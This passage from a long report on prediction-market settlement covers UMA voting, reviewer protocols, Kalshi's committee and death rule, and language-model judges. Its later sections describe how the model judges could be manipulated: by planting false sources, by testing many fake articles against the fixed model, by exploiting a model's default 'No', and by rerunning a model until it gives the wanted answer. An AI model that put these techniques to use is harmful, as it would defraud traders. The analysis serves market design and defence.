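This does not mean that anyone attacked these markets or that the rulings were wrong. The 24 markets are less than 1% of the total, but they almost certainly account for much more than 1% of the money, because they had the most open interest relative to the deposits available at the time.

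The gap has become harder to close because the dollar value of UMA's deposits has fallen since 2025. A market with $5 million of open interest needs about $7.7 million in deposits, and UMA's voters had less than that on some of the dates Liu and colleagues tested. The 19.8 million tokens on deposit in mid-2026 were worth about $10 million at 51 cents each. They could have backed about $6.6 million of open interest in total across all markets in a vote or still in their locked period.

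The Strategy markets alone had $217 million of open interest on June 4, according to CryptoSlate. Even if only a twentieth of that had depended on the May 31 ruling, the disputed market would have needed nearly $17 million in deposits. Liu and colleagues would send such a market straight to the reviewer.

### What a false ruling is worth

Open interest usually overstates what lying voters can win, because they would have to own every share in the false answer to win that much. When it does, the protocol requires larger deposits than it needs, which is wasteful but safe.

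Open interest can also understate the money at risk, because it leaves out bets on other sites that pay according to the same ruling, which Augur's developers counted separately. It can also grow after the vote opens, because trading continues. With $2 million committed to the example market, the liars could create another 500,000 pairs of shares, sell the ones in the true answer, and keep the rest. If they found buyers, a false ruling would then be worth up to $1.8 million to them, while they still risked only $1.3 million. The platform could prevent this by stopping the creation of new shares once it has set the requirement.

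The protocol also would not stop a large voter from profiting by announcing a vote, as someone might have done in the Trump–Xi market, because she could still vote honestly in the end.

Durvasula and Roughgarden's model has the same limitation. They take the profit from each attack as given and describe estimating it as an important open problem.

### When the false payout stands

The reviewer does not reverse payouts, so holders of the false answer keep their winnings, including those who never voted. Holders of the true answer have to rely on compensation. In the example, the liars' $1.3 million is exactly enough to pay them, provided it keeps its value.

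UMA argues that its token would collapse after a corrupt ruling. If the deposits were in UMA tokens and the price fell by 30%, the $1.3 million would shrink to $910,000. *ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, recommends deposits in ether instead, because a small token's total value limits how much its holders can protect. Ether would also be less likely to lose value because of one bad ruling.

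Someone also has to appeal a false ruling, and Liu and colleagues assume that someone always does so in time. A trader who is owed $100,000 will probably post the bond, but if 500 traders are owed $10 each, every one of them may wait for somebody else to post it.

### Questions without one right answer

The theorem does not cover unclear questions, and Liu and colleagues name the Strategy and Zelensky markets as examples. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes another such market, on a peace deal with Iran. The terms required a "permanent" peace, and traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement was enough.

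Excluding these markets removes many of the disputes that people care about most. It also doesn't settle who decides that a question is unclear. If the reviewer decides after the vote, honest voters have to commit their money before they know whether she will treat their reading as a lie. In the Strategy dispute, a reviewer who followed the original rules might have taken the money of everyone who had voted No, even though they had only followed Polymarket's clarification. Voters who foresaw this would commit nothing, and the vote would never open. Voters who had lied would have a strong incentive to argue that the question was unclear.

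### Does the reviewer bring the problem back?

The protocol is so cheap because it relies on a reviewer. Freeman and colleagues' fee would raise about $45,700 in a market with $1 million at risk, because their organizer cannot recognize a lie and must pay voters enough to prefer the truth. Liu and colleagues assume that a reviewer can recognize a lie, so they can rely on the threat of a penalty, which costs nothing when nobody lies.

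How well the threat deters lying depends on how often the reviewer catches false rulings. If she catches nine in ten, liars who risk $1.3 million lose $1.17 million on average, and a false ruling could earn them $130,000. The market would need about $2.2 million in deposits to make up for the false rulings she misses, or $4 million if she caught only half.

She could also take a bribe. Liars who have won the vote can keep up to $1.3 million in deposits if she rules in their favour, so they can offer her nearly that much. Chainlink, a network that supplies outside data to blockchains, has planned its own two-tier system and lists bribery of the nodes that judge disputed reports among the attacks the system must withstand. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, in which the company Gensyn argues for a rival design, makes the broader complaint that a central decider gives a blockchain a single point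 of failure.

Still, the protocol is safer than letting the reviewer decide every dispute. To profit from a false ruling, an attacker would have to both control the vote and corrupt or fool the reviewer. If the voters are honest, the reviewer cannot change who gets paid. She would also have few cases to hear, since the voters could handle premature proposals without her. She influences the other cases because she might hear them, like the judge who hears 20 disputes out of a thousand.

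But a reviewer who has bet can still gain by lying. Suppose a market correctly settles on Yes and she secretly holds 100,000 No shares, which are now worthless. If she declares that the Yes voters lied, she could collect as much as $100,000 of their money in compensation. Honest voters would have no protection against this unless someone else could review her decision.

She would also settle the markets that are too large for the deposits. Nobody else would vote on those, so she would decide the payout where a bribe could be largest.

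## Keeping bettors out of the decision: exchange staff and language models

The reviewer in Liu and colleagues' protocol settles the markets that are too large for voters' deposits. A platform could go further by having its own staff settle every market and forbidding them to bet, as Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange do. Another proposal is to give the decision to a language model, which cannot own shares.

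### How Kalshi decides

Every Kalshi contract names a source for its answer, such as a statistics agency or a sports league. After trading ends, Kalshi checks the source and declares the outcome, which takes from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. A spokesperson told Devor that the company avoids disputes by writing contracts with provisions "for all possible event scenarios".

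When an answer is unclear, Kalshi can refer the question to its Outcome Review Committee. Under Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, which it has since amended, the committee has three members, at least two of whom must be Public Directors, meaning board members without significant ties to the company. The committee has 24 hours to rule, and its decision is final. Only Kalshi can start a review, so traders cannot demand one even if they think the staff are about to make a mistake.

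Kalshi can also decline to choose between Yes and No. If nobody can determine the answer, it may pay at the last traded price, so a Yes share that last sold for 10 cents pays 10 cents and a No share pays 90. Because traders could manipulate the final price, Kalshi reserves the right to reject it and let the committee set a fair one, but this also lets the exchange choose the payout. Some of its golf contracts go further and pay a "last fair price", determined at Kalshi's sole discretion, if a player withdraws before teeing off.

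Polymarket's US exchange has the same legal status as Kalshi. Polymarket got its license by buying another exchange, and executives say they keep the US business separate from the international platform, according to ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). The company has hired former Justice Department and FBI officials to run enforcement and surveillance. Polymarket US says in *Market Integrity* that it is responsible for writing and enforcing its own rules under the CFTC's supervision.

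### Who may not trade

An employee who settles a market alone has *p* = 1 in the inequality *pn* > *L*, so the main safeguard is to make sure she has no position in that market (*n* = 0).

US law pushes exchanges to keep bettors out of settlement decisions. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and must have procedures against conflicts of interest. CFTC Regulation 1.69 bars board and committee members from discussing or voting on matters in which they have an interest. Kalshi has adopted that ban, so a committee member with shares in a market may not help settle it. The CFTC's June 2026 proposal concerns how the agency decides, at an earlier stage, whether a type of event contract is contrary to the public interest.

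Kalshi's other bans cover more people. Employees may not trade on confidential information from their work, which would include a ruling they are about to make. People who work for the source named in a contract may not bet on that contract. People who can influence an event, even slightly, may not bet on it either, so a member of Congress could not bet on a vote she will help decide.

These bans are easier to enforce on an exchange that knows its customers' names than on a blockchain, although an employee could still have a friend bet for her. If the friend holds 10,000 shares in the false answer, a false ruling is worth $10,000 to the two of them. But the employee risks her job and perhaps prosecution, whereas the UMA voter with $5,100 in tokens risks a fine of about $5. Staff who are paid to read the rules can also know enough to judge, contrary to the argument that only traders do.

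Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Polymarket prohibited bets by people in a position to influence an event, on both its US and international platforms. Read broadly, the ban would cover UMA voters. But two months later Polymarket told Barron's that fines deter false votes regardless of a voter's other holdings, which suggests that it does not apply the ban to UMA voters.

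### The Khamenei market

Kalshi ran a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be "out of office" by a given date. The contract had an exception for death, under which shares would pay the last price before he died. When reports emerged on February 28, 2026, that he had been killed, many traders expected Yes to pay $1. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that trading continued for a time before Kalshi halted it, with total volume at about $21.7 million. Particle.news' *Kalshi Sets Pre-Death Payout Rule After Khamenei Bet Dispute* reports that Kalshi used prices from one minute before the strikes on Iran began.

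Suppose Yes stood at 40 cents at that moment. With invented prices and no fees, four traders who each bought 10,000 shares would have done as follows:

| Shares bought | Profit if Yes paid $1 | Profit if Yes paid 40 cents | After Kalshi's refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes at 30 cents, before the strikes | $7,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| No at 70 cents, before the strikes | −$7,000 | −$1,000 | 0 |
| Yes at 80 cents, after the first reports | $2,000 | −$4,000 | 0 |
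| No at 20 cents, after the first reports | −$2,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The last column reflects a promise by Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, to refund all fees and net losses. Particle.news puts the cost at $2.2 million. In the example, Kalshi pays $5,000 because it covers the losses while the winners keep their gains. The biggest winner is the person who heard that Khamenei was dead and then bet on him staying in office.

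A professional trader known as Domer suggested cancelling every trade made between the attack and the halt. That would have removed the last two rows and cut Kalshi's bill in the example to $1,000.

Neither remedy gives the first trader the other $6,000 she would have made from a Yes ruling. Kalshi soon faced a $54 million lawsuit over bets related to the strikes, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Prediction market Kalshi reveals new insider trading rules* (2026). Particle.news reports that Kalshi froze $54–55 million in Khamenei-related trades. That total is well above Breen's figure, perhaps because it covers more than one market.

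Kalshi's case was stronger than Polymarket's in the Strategy dispute, because the exception for death was in Kalshi's published rules and its CFTC filing from the start. Kalshi's headline question was still misleading, because death is an obvious way for a supreme leader to leave office. PredictIt, another US platform, asked a similar question without the exception and paid Yes holders in full.

Kalshi also had to choose which moment's price to use. If Yes had climbed to 70 cents between the first strike and Khamenei's death, using the later price would have moved 30 cents a share from No holders to Yes holders. Kalshi filed a general rule on deaths with the CFTC on March 2, and it took effect on March 17, according to PredictionDesk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*. Kalshi may now halt trading when it reasonably believes that a death has occurred or is imminent, and its committee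 can set a fair value if needed. The rule gives traders clearer notice, but the exchange still chooses when to halt trading.

### What an exchange has at stake

Kalshi can prefer one answer even when it owns no shares and pays winners with traders' own money. The CFTC can prohibit contracts that involve assassination or war, and paying $1 a share on Khamenei's death would have made it harder for Kalshi to argue that it does not run markets on death. An exchange may also want to keep its largest customers happy or avoid admitting a mistake.

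Kalshi's owners can have a more direct interest in how a market settles, because the January 2025 rulebook allows an affiliated company to trade on the exchange for profit. The same holding company owns the affiliate and the exchange, and at least one Kalshi employee sits on both boards. The affiliate must use separate offices and computer systems, gets no confidential information about trading or settlement, and may not trade with Kalshi's money. These rules should prevent the affiliate from learning of a ruling early, but they do not remove the owners' interest in the outcome.

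Kalshi writes the question, chooses the source, declares the answer and decides whether to review that answer. In an emergency, its managers can change a contract's terms after people have bet, although they must notify the CFTC within 24 hours. Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025), for example, amended contracts that Kalshi had already certified to the CFTC. Polymarket's international platform can post a clarification without telling any regulator.

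Traders have little recourse within the exchange. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that Kalshi offers no formal arbitration, independent appeal or ombudsman for settlements. One trader who lost money on a wrongly settled Oscars market found that the only option was to "yell at them in discord".

Traders can sue Kalshi, and the CFTC can overrule it. On June 29, 2026, a Michigan court issued a temporary restraining order against Kalshi, which then adopted an emergency rule to close out certain contracts involving Michigan residents. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) blocked the rule and required Kalshi to honor the trades. That dispute was about ending contracts early, so it is weak evidence that the agency would step in if Kalshi resolved a single market incorrectly.

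### Fixing the judge before anyone bets

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wants to remove this discretion. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, he proposes the following procedure:

1. Whoever opens a market writes the question and names the exact version of a language model, the prompt it will receive and the sources it may consult.
2. The platform records all this on a blockchain so that nobody can alter it.
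3. Traders inspect the arrangement and stay away if they dislike it.
4. After the event, the platform runs that model with that prompt, and the market pays on its answer.

A language model owns no UMA tokens and cannot benefit from a bribe. Hall notes that conflicts of interest also arise outside cryptocurrency. For example, in the market for credit default swaps, which pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt, committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred.

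Fixing everything in advance would also have prevented Polymarket's late clarification in the Strategy market, but it can lock in a mistake. Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, which depended on a federal agency's website. Donald Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the agency did not update the site until the next day, so traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. A model told to follow the website would have given the same answer.

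### How often models get past markets right

Researchers at Chainlink used OpenAI's GPT-4o to settle Polymarket questions that had each drawn more than $100,000 in trading (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025, *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*). UMA (2025) built a bot that posts recommended answers to live Polymarket questions but does not settle them. Tarun Kota of Yale gave three models the same search results for each of 1,189 past Kalshi questions and combined their answers, giving more weight to confident ones (*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*).

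| Test | Questions | Overall accuracy | Sports | A harder category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vass and colleagues | 1,660 | 89.3% | 99.7% | Politics, 84.3% |
| UMA | Over 3,000 | 78% | 99.3%, including asset prices | Whether someone says a given word, 72% |
| Kota | 1,189 | 83.4% | 92.9% | Companies, 58.0% |

The overall figures are hard to compare. UMA's bot often answered "too early" when the evidence was thin, and it was right on 95% of the questions that ended in a plain yes or no. Kota points out that GPT-4o may have learned some of the outcomes in training, and kept only questions that closed after the cutoff dates of the models in the new test. Of those questions, 59% ended in No, so always answering No would have been 59% accurate. All three tests also score answers against the platform's own ruling, so an answer that differed from a bad ruling would count as wrong.

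The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But some of the errors came from the search results rather than the models' reasoning. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten search results mentioned him, and all three models answered No. Another was whether the S&P 500 would rise above a certain level. It did, but the search returned only old forecasts, and the models again answered No because nothing confirmed the rise.

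In a third case, the search results implied that Republican budget legislation would cut about $825 billion from Medicaid, more than the $800 billion the question required. The models accepted the figure but answered No because no source stated that the bill had become law. Vass and colleagues found that GPT-4o also had trouble with the order of events and with counting, such as how often Elon Musk had tweeted about a cryptocurrency in a given month.

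Three independent judges who are each right 82% of the time should reach about 91% by majority vote, but the models' majority vote in Kota's test was right only 83% of the time. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77% of cases. Letting the models read each other's arguments lowered accuracy to 76%.

Agreement still helped show which answers were reliable. On the 563 questions where all three agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.9% of the time, making about 12 mistakes. On the other 626, the majority was right about 69% of the time.

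### Influencing a judge that cannot bet

A model's own *n* is always zero, but people who influence its decision can have positions, including those who write the prompt, publish the sources or run the software.

The simplest attack is to plant evidence. Hall describes a market on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. A model that read the map would have repeated the error. Hall recommends relying on many different sources, and *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models* explains why this helps. A false source can shift a model's estimate by no more than the weight the model gives that source. If the model gives a newspaper a tenth of the total weight, planting a story there moves the estimate by at most ten percentage points.

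That is good protection when the evidence is overwhelming. But if the honest estimate is 57%, the same story lowers it to 47% and reverses an all-or-nothing payout. The calculation also assumes that the other sources stay honest, but news sites often copy each other.

Fixing the model in advance lets an attacker test ways to fool it. Kota puts the cost of UMA's bot at about half a cent per answer. At that price, someone could privately test 1,000 versions of a false article on the chosen model for $5, then publish the one that worked best. Someone trying to bribe a human committee has no comparable way to test the bribe first.

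An attacker may not need a false article. In the three Kalshi examples, the models answered No when they found no confirmation of Yes. Someone who knows this could write a question about an event that is likely to happen but unlikely to make the news, then buy No shares. This tactic resembles the trick questions on Augur, except that here the ruling would be wrong.

Hall replies that it matters more for a judge to be predictable than perfect, because traders who know how a model tends to rule can allow for that in the price. This protects careful traders, but the price is then partly a forecast of the model's answer instead of the event. Hall also considers the risk that someone corrupts a model's training data, and reasonably thinks this too slow and uncertain to be worthwhile for most markets.

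### Delphi, where the market's creator can hold shares

One platform, Delphi, already pays out on a model's verdict. Gensyn launched it in April 2026, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Gensyn's backers include a16z crypto, which published Hall's proposal.

Anyone can create a market on Delphi. The creator picks the judge from a list of models and writes the prompt, starting from a template. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* argues that creators know their questions best and that vague prompts are the easiest way to get a wrong answer. The creator also puts up the initial money and keeps a position in the market.

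One of the two kinds of judge described in Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* is a model run by a company such as OpenAI. It can search the web, but nobody can repeat a run and be sure of getting the same result. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues that AI judges can fix prediction markets only if their decisions are reproducible. If a model gives the false answer one time in ten, a market creator who wants that answer and can run the model ten times, reporting only the result she likes, has a 65% chance of getting it.

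The other kind of judge runs in software that produces a receipt, which anyone can use to repeat the calculation exactly. But the market's creator looks up the facts for this judge and adds them to the prompt. In Gensyn's example, the market is on whether oil will exceed $120, and the creator enters the actual price of $107, so the model outputs No. If she had entered $125, the model would have output Yes and the receipt would still have been valid.

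A creator with a position is therefore much like a judge who has bet, with a *p* close to 1. She earns 1.5% of the trading volume when the market settles, so a market with $100,000 in volume pays her $1,500 whichever answer she gives. If Yes would add $10,000 to the value of her shares, only the risk of getting caught deters her from wrongly answering Yes.

Gensyn replies that every market lists its data sources, so anyone can compare the creator's figure with the original. That makes a lie about the oil price easy to expose, but exposing it does not by itself get traders their money back. Gensyn's documentation also suggests that traders look for creators who have settled all their markets, but that record does not show whether they settled them correctly. Gensyn now lets creators hire outside companies to run the reproducible models, which would help more if those companies also collected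 the data.

### Staff, models and open votes compared

| | Exchange staff | Language model | UMA vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time for every market | About half a cent per answer for UMA's bot | Many voters' time for each disputed market |
| Speed | One to more than twelve hours, plus up to 24 for a review | One run of the model, once evidence is available | Four to six days if a dispute reaches a vote |
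| Who is accountable | A named company, to courts and the CFTC | Unclear: the creator, the platform or the model's maker | Mostly anonymous voters, who risk 0.1% of their stake |
| Single point of failure | The company | A flaw in a model that many markets share | A few large holders, or Polymarket's clarifications |

Language models are by far the cheapest judges, which matters most for small markets that could never afford a careful human one. Gensyn argues that their mistakes are also easier to trace, because a bad ruling comes from a particular prompt, model and run. But tracing a mistake does not establish who should pay for it. Kalshi spent $2.2 million on refunds after the Khamenei ruling, and it has reason to do so again because it has a license to protect.

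Kota and UMA both favor using models for easy questions and leaving hard ones to people. Under Kota's strictest rule, models would settle 47% of the Kalshi questions and people would decide the rest. UMA plans to let its bot propose answers while token holders continue to rule on disputes. Voters who have bet would therefore still decide the cases where their bets matter most. An exchange could send those cases to staff who are barred from trading, but a platform that lets people bet anonymously cannot reliably enforce such a ban.
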